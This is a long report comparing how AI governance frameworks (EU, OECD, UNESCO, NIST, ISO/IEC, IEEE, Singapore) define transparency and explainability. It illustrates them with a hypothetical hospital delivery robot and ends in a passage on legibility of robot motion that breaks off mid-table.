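# Explainability as a requirement of trustworthy AI in governance and robotics

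## Why trustworthy AI is expected to be explainable

Explainability is a system's ability to make the reasons for its behaviour clear to a given audience. Governments, companies and engineering bodies have published hundreds of documents on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), and most list explainability, or the broader idea of transparency, as a requirement for trustworthy systems. Transparency means that people get the information they need about a system, which may include the reasons behind a decision, the origin of the data, the system's purpose, or the fact that it is a machine. Both ideas apply to programs that score loan applicants and to robots that carry medicines in hospitals.

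### Who writes the frameworks, and what force they have

A trustworthy AI framework is a published set of principles or requirements that a system should meet before people rely on it. Some frameworks contain only principles, while others add a checklist or a test.

The best-known European framework is the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, formed in 2018. The group had 52 members, according to LexBlog. It received more than 500 comments on its first draft and presented the final text in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Explanation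 comes under transparency. The guidelines have no legal force. In 2020 the group turned them into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

Governments have also written frameworks jointly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The third of its five principles is "transparency and explainability". Eight non-members, among them Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine, had signed up to the recommendation by December 2023 (OECD, 2024). Most OECD instruments are not legally binding, but JD Supra's *AI Watch* describes a recommendation as a political commitment that the countries behind it are expected to try to carry out. UNESCO, the UN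 agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a recommendation for its 193 member states. The ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation include transparency and explainability, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025).

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a more technical kind of document, a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. A product must meet the requirements of such a standard before its maker can label it compliant. A maker that doesn't seek the label can ignore them unless a law or a customer requires compliance.

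Few AI ethics guidelines are binding. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines from 37 countries and found that 98% offered guidance without legal obligation, while only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a few did both). The EU's AI Act is the prominent exception. According to *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), many concerns from the earlier initiatives became enforceable through the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

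### Trust and trustworthiness

The frameworks set conditions for systems, which are separate from how users feel about those systems. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the AI system, from trust, an attitude that users have to grant, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. However, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for an objective attribute of the system and others for the user's perception of it. A list of requirements presupposes the first sense, in which trustworthiness means the qualities that make trust in a system warranted.

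*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in terms of a "contract", meaning some behaviour that a person expects of a system, such as correct answers or equal treatment of two groups. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if she believes it will keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so trust requires that she perceive some risk.

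On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers could test this in principle by measuring how much people trust the system, secretly making it worse or better at its job, and measuring again. If a hospital visitor trusts a delivery robot because of its friendly screen, making its obstacle detector worse won't change her trust, which shows that her trust was unwarranted. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is.

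Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining AI systems, commonly give "increasing trust" as their motive. Jacovi and Miller reply that a good explanation should sometimes increase distrust, when the system does not deserve trust. They also describe a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one kind of case, its user knows when to rely on it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

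### Opaque models, interpretable models and explanations

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has a classifier, software that sorts sensor readings into categories. The classifier labels whatever is ahead as a person or an object, and the robot leaves more room for people.

The classifier could be a small decision tree that checks whether something is warm and, if so, whether it is taller than half a metre. Anything that passes both checks is labelled a "person", and everything else is labelled an "object". This model is interpretable because a person can follow its workings directly. A technician who reads it will notice, before any accident, that it classifies a patient lying on the floor as an object. This advantage depends on the tree's size, since nobody can follow one with ten thousand branches.

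The classifier could instead be a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled camera images. Its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a question like "is it warm?". The technician can print them all out and still have no idea why the robot mistook a crouching nurse for a box. People call such a model opaque, or a black box.

A post hoc explanation is produced by analysing a model after it has been built. Many methods alter the input and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the label given to the crouching nurse. One widely used technique, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula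 approximates the network's behaviour around that one image and may be badly wrong elsewhere. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, an engineer can shuffle the values of one feature among thousands of recorded cases and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall means that the model relies heavily on that feature.

Another common method, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the input features using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Suppose a version of the classifier uses only warmth and height, and its score for "person" is 0.1 with neither reading, 0.5 with warmth alone, 0.3 with height alone and 0.9 with both. Warmth adds 0.4 if it comes first (0.5 − 0.1) and 0.6 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.3), so its average contribution is 0.5. The same calculation for height gives 0.3. The two contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between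 the score with both readings and the score with neither.

Post hoc explanations are estimates and can be wrong about the model they describe. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the actual causes of the model's behaviour. Unfaithful explanations are an acute problem for language models, which can generate fluent accounts of their own output that may be unreliable.

### From credit scoring to the 2019 guidelines

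The demand for explanations of automated decisions predates current AI. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*, trace it to American credit laws of the 1970s, under which lenders must tell consumers the reasons for an adverse decision, including one based on automated scoring. A 1995 EU directive gave individuals a right to learn about the "logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Some early AI systems could easily meet such a demand. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks don't use hand-written rules, so their outputs can't be explained in this way.

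In September 2010, two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to discuss robots. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the organisers required no document, but the academics present wanted something to show for their time. The group wrote five rules, the Principles of Robotics, and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) later published them in a journal as *Principles of robotics*, still with the statement that they were "not intended as hard-and-fast laws". The rules are for the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group regarded robots as tools that cannot bear responsibility.

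Under the fourth rule, which concerns transparency, designers should not make robots that deceive and exploit vulnerable users; "instead their machine nature should be transparent". The group had robot toys and companions in mind. Once an owner is attached to such a toy, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge for them. An owner should therefore be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot really is. Boden and colleagues call this the hardest rule to word. They left open how to apply it, but suggested visible bar-codes or a public register of what each robot does. Winfield and colleagues take the rule to mean that users should be well aware of the robot's artificial nature. A robot could fully comply with the rule without ever giving reasons for its actions.

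By 2017 the emphasis had moved to the reasons behind a system's decisions. Wachter and colleagues pointed to Tesla's cars, whose software classifies pedestrians; the Knightscope security robot, which classifies threats; and the companion robot Pepper, which classifies its user's emotions. They called for precise regulation and for ways to explain and audit inscrutable systems, and they warned against regulating robots and algorithms separately. They argued that people have the same wish to understand a security robot as a predictive policing program, because both identify threats by automated processing for the sake of public safety.

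Of the 200 guideline documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014, but by 2018 it was the dominant one. The reviewers suggest that a run of scandals and accidents may have drawn attention to the field. Their examples are the COMPAS software for predicting reoffending, Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising, and a death caused by a self-driving Uber car.

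The figure that later writers quote most comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines, including the Principles of Robotics, and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came second with 68, and no principle appeared in all 84. The survey counted explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing" as transparency, so a company's promise to disclose how it uses data counted as much as a demand that a system explain its decisions. The documents also differed on what to disclose, with proposals including source code, limitations, legal responsibility and investments in AI. The sample was skewed as well. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, the US and the UK together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South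 American country had produced one. The survey is good evidence that the word "transparency" had become nearly universal among the institutions publishing in this period, but weaker evidence that they wanted the same thing.

### The reasons given for the requirement

The documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed mostly present transparency as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. Some also give legal reasons or say it fosters trust, and a few connect it with democratic participation. Winfield and colleagues argue that autonomous systems should be transparent because they go wrong and somebody has to discover how and why, because users need to understand them, and because accountability is impossible without transparency.

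Engineers want AI systems to be explainable so that they can find faults. An image-recognition system from 2017 identified pictures of horses by a copyright tag that many of them happened to carry. Its answers looked right, so engineers could find the problem only by inspecting what the system relied on. The hospital robot's network might similarly have learned to recognise patients by their gowns, in which case it could fail with a visitor in a coat.

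Users need explanations to know what a system can do and when to overrule it. A nurse who understands that the robot works poorly around people on the floor will not send it down a corridor where somebody has fallen. Explanations also support accountability after harm, because an investigator has to reconstruct what the system did and on what basis to decide whether the manufacturer, the hospital or an operator is at fault. People affected by a decision need an explanation to contest it, which is the reason behind the old credit laws. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of an unpaid debt can show that she paid it. The OECD principle likewise covers information that lets adversely affected people challenge an output.

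### What changes when the system is a robot

If Wachter and colleagues are right that people's wish to understand a system doesn't depend on its hardware, all of these reasons also apply to robots. However, people need the information in different circumstances.

Because robots move, they can injure people, and a collision can't be reversed later the way a loan refusal can. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) uses the 2018 Uber crash, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, as its example of physical harm from unreliable AI.

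A robot also acts in real time. Someone in its path has a second or two to work out where it is going, and must do so from its movement because a written explanation is useless at that moment. Roboticists study this as legibility. Movement can show where a robot is going, but *Robot transparency, trust and utility* reports that non-specialists find it hard to form a useful mental model of a robot's reasoning from observed behaviour alone. Sensor readings and internal states are lost afterwards unless the robot stored them, so Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder essential.

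A robot in a public place comes close to people who never chose to use it. A loan applicant knows that she has applied for something, but a pedestrian beside a delivery robot has not read a manual or agreed to any terms, and may not know that its cameras are recording her. Jacovi and Miller define trust as involving the acceptance of vulnerability, but the pedestrian is vulnerable even if she has not accepted it.

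## How AI governance documents define transparency and explainability

The same incident can satisfy one framework's definition of transparency or explainability and fail another's. Suppose a hospital robot is delivering medicine to a ward when it turns round and drives back to the pharmacy. The nurse waiting for the medicine wants to know why.

The robot's planning software follows a short list of rules. If its floor detector, a neural network that examines camera images, can't confirm that the way ahead is clear, the robot goes back. If the way is clear but more than five people are in the corridor, it also goes back. Otherwise it drives on. That afternoon, glare from low sun on a freshly polished floor blinded the camera, so the detector couldn't confirm a clear path and the robot went back under the first rule. There were also six people in the corridor, enough to trigger the second rule,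 but the planning software had already decided and never counted them.

In case A, the maker has published all of the robot's code, including the weights of the neural network, and offers nothing else.

In case B, the robot's screen shows the message "Corridor too busy". A separate program writes these messages by picking a familiar reason that fits the scene. It has no access to the planning software's actual decision.

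In case C, the screen shows the true cause: "Traversability confidence below threshold, image saturation 0.91, fallback to dock". The nurse doesn't know that traversability means whether the robot can drive over a patch of floor, or that saturation means that part of the picture is too bright to show any detail.

### Explanation as part of transparency

PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidance for researchers, lists the three parts of the EU expert group's transparency requirement as "traceability, explainability and communication". Traceability means documenting the data, algorithms and steps that led to a decision, so that someone can later work out why it was wrong. For the delivery robot, this would include the camera image from the corridor and how the maker collected and labelled the detector's training images. Communication means telling people about a system's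 capabilities and limits, and making sure they know they are dealing with a machine.

In the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI defines explainability as covering both the technical process and the human decisions around it. When a system has "a significant impact on people's lives", it should be possible to demand an explanation of how it reached its decision. If a hospital uses a robot for deliveries, a late delivery of insulin would probably count as a significant impact, while a late delivery of blankets probably would not. The explanation should be "timely and adapted to the expertise of the stakeholder concerned", who could be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The organisation should also be able to explain its design choices, its reasons for deploying the system and how far the system shapes its own decisions, so the hospital would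 have to explain why it sends medicine by robot. The expert group recognised that making a system more explainable may make it less accurate.

The transparency requirement rests on explicability, one of the group's four ethical principles. Under this principle, processes should be transparent, developers should be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group qualified the last requirement because it is not always possible to explain why an opaque model produced a given output. In such cases, measures such as traceability, auditing and openness about the system's capabilities can take the place of an explanation. A robot with an opaque detector could therefore comply in principle even if no one could explain why it turned back.

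The IEEE standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft, published in 2022 as IEEE 7001, also treats explanation as part of transparency. In this standard, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information from the system itself or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. The standard sets separate levels of transparency for different groups. At one of the higher levels for users, a user can ask the system to explain what it has just done. Most of the other frameworks don't mention honesty in their definitions, perhaps because their drafters took it for granted.

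### Two terms in one principle

The OECD puts both words in the heading of Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", but defines neither of them separately. Instead, the principle gives duties to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including an organisation that deploys it. Both the robot's maker and the hospital are AI actors. They should provide "meaningful information" that suits the context and the current state of the technology, and they should do so for four purposes:

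1. to foster a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations;
2. to make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including at work;
3. "where feasible and useful", to give plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic that led to an output, so that the people affected can understand it;
4. to enable people whom the system has adversely affected to challenge its output.

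The hospital could do much to meet the first two duties with a leaflet and a sign on the robot. The third duty is closest to what other frameworks call explainability, and it is the only one qualified by "where feasible and useful". It also lets the AI actor choose what to explain, because the wording is factors, processes "and/or" logic. The fourth duty has no such qualification, so a patient who suffers because her medicine arrived late should get the information she needs to challenge what the robot did, even if a full explanation of the detector isn't feasible.

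The EU guidelines place traceability under transparency, whereas the OECD now places it under accountability. It was part of the OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety until May 2024, when the OECD expanded the text on traceability and moved it to accountability as "the most appropriate principle". AI actors should now be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. A log of the robot's camera images therefore counts as transparency under the EU guidelines and as accountability under the OECD principles. If the hospital checked its robot only against Principle 1.3, it could overlook the log, although the OECD asks readers to consider the principles as a whole.

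UNESCO's 2021 recommendation also covers transparency and explainability in a single principle, but it defines each term. Transparency aims to give people appropriate information so that they can understand a system and trust it. Explainability means making a system's outcome intelligible and giving insight into it. It also covers the input, output and working of each algorithmic building block, and how each contributes to the outcome. This definition covers more of the system's inner workings than the OECD's third duty, so an explanation of the robot's turn would have to cover the detector and the planning rules separately, and how they combine. UNESCO accepts that both aims may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security.

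Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies whose second edition appeared in 2020, asks for decisions that are explainable, transparent and fair. A company can explain how a model's algorithms work, how the decision-making process uses the model's predictions, or both. The second option is useful when part of a system is opaque. For example, a hospital could explain that its robot turns back whenever its detector fails to confirm a clear path, without explaining how the detector works. If a company can't practicably explain a model, it can document that the model gives the same result in the same circumstances. Engineers could show, for example, that the robot turns back every time the sun hits a polished floor. The framework treats this consistency as a source of some assurance when explanation is out of reach, not as equivalent to explainability.

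### Three separate characteristics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates transparency and explainability more sharply. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as two of seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. The others are validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, privacy, and fairness.

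NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs "is available to individuals interacting with such a system", whether or not they know that they are interacting with it. This last condition is relevant to robots because a person who steps aside for a delivery robot may not think of herself as its user. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability is "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

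For the robot, the answer to "what happened" is that it turned round at a certain time and returned to the pharmacy with the medicine still on board. The answer to "how" is that the detector's confidence fell below a threshold and a planning rule sent the robot back. The answer to "why", in terms that matter to the nurse, is that the robot couldn't detect whether the floor was clear and is built not to drive forward unless it can. She can infer from this that lowering the window blind might help. According to NIST, developers can reduce the risk from poor explainability by describing how the system functions in a way that suits the user's role, knowledge and skill. They can often reduce the risk from poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation.

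AI researchers, by contrast, usually call a model interpretable if people can read it, as they can a small decision tree. A hospital that buys an "interpretable" robot could therefore get either a readable model or an opaque one with a screen that helps users understand its output, so the contract would have to specify which meaning applies.

NIST is also revising the framework, according to its web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics appears in the three definitions, so the instruction gives no reason to expect new ones, though NIST could still change them in the same revision.

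### The ISO vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their standard 22989 sets out a common vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022). Its chapter on trustworthiness has separate entries for explainability and transparency, as well as for robustness, controllability, predictability and other terms. The standard also defines a robot as an automation system that performs tasks in the physical world by sensing its surroundings and using control software. The robot includes its control system, so its planning rules are part of the robot.

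ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted the ISO definition of explainability to keep its terms aligned with the standard. Under this definition, an explainable system can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that humans can understand. The explanation is meant to answer the question "why" without arguing that the system chose the best course of action, so an explanation of the robot's turn does not have to show that going back was wise. NIST assigns the question "why" to interpretability instead, and ITI notes that people often use the two words interchangeably.

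In November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published a whole standard on transparency, number 12792. European standards bodies adopted it without changes. It catalogues the information that an organisation might disclose, and divides it into four levels:

- The context level covers a system's effects on society and the environment, including labour practices. For the delivery robot, this could include what the hospital told its porters about the robot's effect on their jobs.
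- The system level includes intended uses, limitations and precluded uses, such as a warning about strong glare.
- The model level describes components like the floor detector.
- The dataset level covers where the training images came from and what biases they have.

The catalogue is modular because one company's system often contains another company's model. If a robot's maker bought the detector from a supplier, the maker can refer to the supplier's documentation and add its own account of the complete robot. Organisations don't have to disclose everything in the catalogue. They can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item, and some disclosures may be inappropriate or illegal. The standard gives proprietary source code as an example of something a company should not be expected to release. It also distinguishes a system's transparency from an organisation's, which concerns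 how the organisation communicates its activities and decisions.

### Explainability as the umbrella term

Two months earlier, ISO/IEC (2025) had published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. TS 6254 notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, where people discuss the same methods as explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. It uses "explainability" as the umbrella term to help organisations meet regulatory requirements whichever word a regulator has used.

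The specification defines explainability as the property of a system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour. The term includes what some researchers call interpretability, and the specification does not distinguish the two. It excludes transparency, which is defined separately, and AI literacy, meaning people's general knowledge of AI.

The 2022 definition concerns what the system can express, while the new one concerns what people can comprehend, by whatever means. An engineer might cover the robot's camera, change the lighting and study how the detector responds. If she works out why the robot turned back, her methods count towards explainability even though the robot has expressed nothing. The specification calls the result of such understanding an interpretation, and people can reach one by observation alone. A nurse who has seen the robot turn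 back on three sunny afternoons may reach the right interpretation without an engineer.

The 2022 definition requires only that "humans" can understand the factors, so a system whose factors only its engineers understand could meet it. The 2025 definition refers to a given audience, so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to the nurses who work beside it.

The definition of transparency has changed less. Under the 2022 definition, organisations make appropriate information available to relevant stakeholders. ISO/IEC TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated" and records the substitution in a note. In the introduction to ISO/IEC 12792, stakeholders have to "receive relevant information", which is stronger still, but a later clause returns to "made available". A maker can make information available by posting it on a website that nurses never visit, but it is harder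 to argue that those nurses have received it.

The two documents also relate explainability to trustworthiness differently. ISO/IEC 22989 lists it among the aspects of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" and gives a dozen example characteristics, including transparency but not explainability. The list isn't exhaustive, so the omission doesn't rule explainability out. Still, its drafters describe the overarching goal of explainability as evaluating whether systems are trustworthy. This makes explainability a means of checking a robot's other qualities, such as safety, and leaves open whether a robot already checked in some other way would need it.

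### Rationale and justification

The 2025 definition of explainability in ISO/IEC TS 6254 requires people to comprehend the "reasons" for a system's behaviour. The specification allows two kinds of reason, rationales and justifications. Whether the message in case B counts as an explanation depends on the difference between them.

The specification first defines the parts of a decision. Outcomes are the options a system considers, which for the robot might be to drive on, wait or go back. The decision is the outcome it chooses, and the decision process is the steps and criteria by which it chooses. A cause is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision, including the presence or absence of a step in the process.

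A rationale is the information, or analysis of information, on which a system bases its decisions. A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the process on that occasion. The glare is a rationale for the robot's turn because it lowered the detector's confidence and triggered the first rule. A rationale for a system in general identifies causes that can affect its behaviour. "The robot goes back if it can't see the floor or if the corridor is crowded" is a correct rationale of this kind, but it doesn't tell the nurse which condition applied.

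A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes", given "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". The six people in the corridor are a justification for going back because, even if the floor had been visible, the second rule would have produced the same decision, but they are not a rationale, because the planning software never counted them. If there had been only three people, the message "Corridor too busy" would have been neither, however plausible it looked to the nurse, because three people would not have been enough to send the robot back.

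The two categories can overlap. The camera's inability to see the floor was both the actual cause of the turn and sufficient for it under the rules. Other rationales are insufficient by themselves. The polished floor contributed to the glare but would have caused no trouble on a cloudy day, so a message that mentioned only the polish would give a real cause but not enough information to determine the decision.

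ISO defines an explanation as the result of expressing a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand, so an explanation can be entirely about things that had no effect on the decision.

The specification offers some support for putting the audience's needs first. A developer benefits from an account of a system's inner workings because she can change the system. A loan applicant can't, so she benefits more from hearing about things she understands and controls. There are often several influential paths from a system's input to its output, and an explanation can pick those within her control. The specification says this selection can put comprehension and control ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". This is a good argument for selecting from the actual causes, since an applicant who hears about her unpaid debt, and nothing about forty minor variables,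 has learned something true that she can act on. It's a weaker argument for naming something that played no part, because she might change it and get the same refusal.

Justifications also serve some of the specification's stated purposes badly. Explainability is meant to help people identify the causes of an incorrect decision and ensure that a system decided for the right reasons, but only a rationale can do either. It is also meant to strengthen confidence in the system, which a justification might well do whether or not the system deserves that confidence.

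### How the terms relate

The frameworks arrange the two terms in different ways, and a few of them do not fit neatly into one category.

| Framework | Relation between the terms | Where explainability belongs |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Explainability is part of transparency | Beside traceability and communication |
| IEEE 7001 | Explanation is part of transparency | Among the higher levels of transparency for users |
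| OECD | One principle, with no separate definitions | Closest to the third of four duties |
| UNESCO, 2021 | One principle, with a definition for each | Closely linked to transparency |
| Singapore, 2020 | Separate qualities in one principle | Beside transparency and fairness |
| NIST | Separate characteristics | Paired with interpretability |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Separate characteristics | Under trustworthiness |
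| ISO/IEC 12792 | Separate, using the vocabulary of 22989 | Outside the definition of transparency |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability is the umbrella term for interpretability | Separate from transparency |

The umbrella term differs between frameworks. The EU guidelines treat explainability as part of transparency. The ISO specification treats explainability as broader than interpretability, but does not include transparency in it. No framework in the table makes transparency part of explainability.

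The meaning of a transparency claim depends on whether the governance document includes explainability under transparency. A hospital that calls its robot transparent under the EU guidelines implies that it has addressed explainability, or at least the substitutes the guidelines allow for opaque models. The same claim does not cover explainability under the NIST framework.

### Applying the definitions to the robot

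None of the issuing bodies has ruled on a case like the robot's, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to what the nurse learns. Verdicts marked with a dagger are this report's interpretation, and a careful reader could disagree with them. The unmarked verdicts follow fairly directly from the definitions.

| Definition | A: published code | B: plausible reason | C: engineers' jargon |
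|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, explainability | Not met | Not met† | Not met |
| IEEE 7001, transparency | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| OECD, third duty | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| UNESCO, explainability | Not met† | Not met† | Not met† |
| Singapore, explainability | Not met† | Not met† | Not met† |
| NIST, transparency | Partly met† | Partly met† | Partly met† |
| NIST, explainability | Partly met† | Not met† | Partly met† |
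| NIST, interpretability | Not met† | Not met† | Not met |
| ISO/IEC 22989, transparency | Partly met† | Not met† | Partly met† |
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | Not met† | Not met | Met† |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Not met | Met† | Not met |

Case A fares best under definitions that require only that information be available, because anyone can download the published code. But the nurse can't learn from the code what happened that afternoon. An engineer who reads the planning rules will learn that two conditions can send the robot back, but she can't tell which one applied without a record of the camera's input. The code would therefore have to come with a log, which the EU group would classify under traceability and the OECD under accountability.

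The neural network's weights add little for either reader. ISO/IEC TS 6254 separates two properties that are usually both called a "black box". A closed box gives outsiders only its outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. Under the specification, millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible. Publication means the detector is no longer a closed box, but it is still opaque. A requirement to publish source code would solve only the first problem, and ISO/IEC 12792 treats the commercial cost of doing so as a legitimate reason to refuse.

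In Case B, the definitions differ on whether a reason has to be a cause. The IEEE definition excludes the message because it requires information relevant to causes. The OECD's third duty concerns what "led to" the output, and the 2022 ISO definition concerns factors "influencing" it, so mentioning the six people satisfies neither. The EU guidelines call for an explanation of the decision-making process, which most naturally means the process that took place. NIST's definition of transparency is partly met because the screen at least confirms that the robot turned back on purpose.

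Only the definition in ISO/IEC TS 6254 appears to cover the message. It requires comprehending reasons, and the nurse comprehends a justification, which is a kind of reason. One could object that the definition is meant to cover justifications only when nobody can find out the real causes, but it contains no such condition.

The specification does include a concept that shows the message's weakness. Behavioural accuracy is the match between the decisions an explanation leads people to expect and those the system makes. "Corridor too busy" matches the turn the robot has already made. But when the nurse asks everybody to leave and expects the robot to come through, it turns back again because the sun is still on the floor. Testing only the original incident would not have revealed the problem. Somebody evaluating the robot's messages would need to change the condition the message gives as the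 reason, by emptying the corridor, and check whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

In case C the message is faithful, but whether the system meets a definition depends on who reads the message. A maintenance engineer would understand it, so for her the system meets most of the definitions. For the nurse, it fails those that require plain language or an explanation adapted to the stakeholder's expertise. The 2022 ISO definition is the exception, because it can be read as requiring only that some humans understand the factors. The drafters probably did not intend this literal reading, but a manufacturer with a jargon-filled screen could defend it.

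The maker in case C has the easiest repair of the three. Its software has already identified the cause, so the maker only has to translate the message into something like "Turned back because glare hid the floor". The nurse can then lower the blind and send the robot out again, and the engineer can still look up the saturation figure in the log. The maker in case B would have to connect the program that writes the messages to the one that makes the decisions.

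## How robotics defines a robot that people can understand

The governance frameworks mostly concern information that people receive about a system. Roboticists also study what people can work out by watching a robot, such as where it is going and what it will do next. They use different terms for a robot's behaviour depending on what people can infer from it, but they don't always agree on what each term means.

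### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of robot motion, based on two inferences that people make about each other. Someone who sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that he wants coffee, and someone who already knows he wants coffee expects him to reach for the beans. Legible motion lets an observer infer quickly and confidently what a robot is reaching for. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when she already knows the robot's goal.

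A robot's motion can be predictable without making its intentions clear, though some roboticists had assumed that one ensured the other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate this with handwriting. People write their diaries with little effort, so a friend who opened one would expect the usual scrawl but might be unable to read it.

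To calculate either property, a robot needs a model of its observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement. A cost function, C, assigns each path a number that is lower for more efficient paths. For example, C could be the path's length. The predictability score is exp(−C), so the most efficient path is the most predictable.

For legibility, the model estimates how probable each goal seems to someone who has seen only part of the movement. When the hand has travelled from its start, S, to a point Q, the probability of goal G is:

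P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the movement, C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal. The formula compares the cost of reaching the goal through the observed movement with the lowest possible cost from the start. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

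The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability of the actual goal, G*:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) falls with time, so a robot scores higher if it makes its goal clear early. For a movement that lasts T seconds, f(t) could be T − t.

Suppose two cups stand 30 cm apart on a table, 36 cm in front of a robot's hand. The blue cup is to the left and the red cup to the right, each 39 cm from the hand. The robot's goal is the red cup, but the observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the goal. Let the cost of a path be its length in units of 10 cm. The length of the path so far is the same for both goals and cancels out, as do the equal distances from the start. The probability the observer assigns to the red cup is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much closer the hand is to the red cup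 than to the blue one, in units of 10 cm.

A straight reach covers 39 cm in three seconds. A bent reach swings to the right first. After one second the hand is 12 cm right of its start and 5 cm forward, and after two seconds it is 17 cm right and 17 cm forward. It speeds up at the end and also arrives after three seconds, having travelled 45 cm.

| Reach and time | Distance to red cup | Distance to blue cup | Probability of red cup |
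|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, after 1 second | 26.0 cm | 31.2 cm | 63% |
| Bent, after 1 second | 31.1 cm | 41.1 cm | 73% |
| Straight, after 2 seconds | 13.0 cm | 27.7 cm | 81% |
| Bent, after 2 seconds | 19.1 cm | 37.2 cm | 86% |

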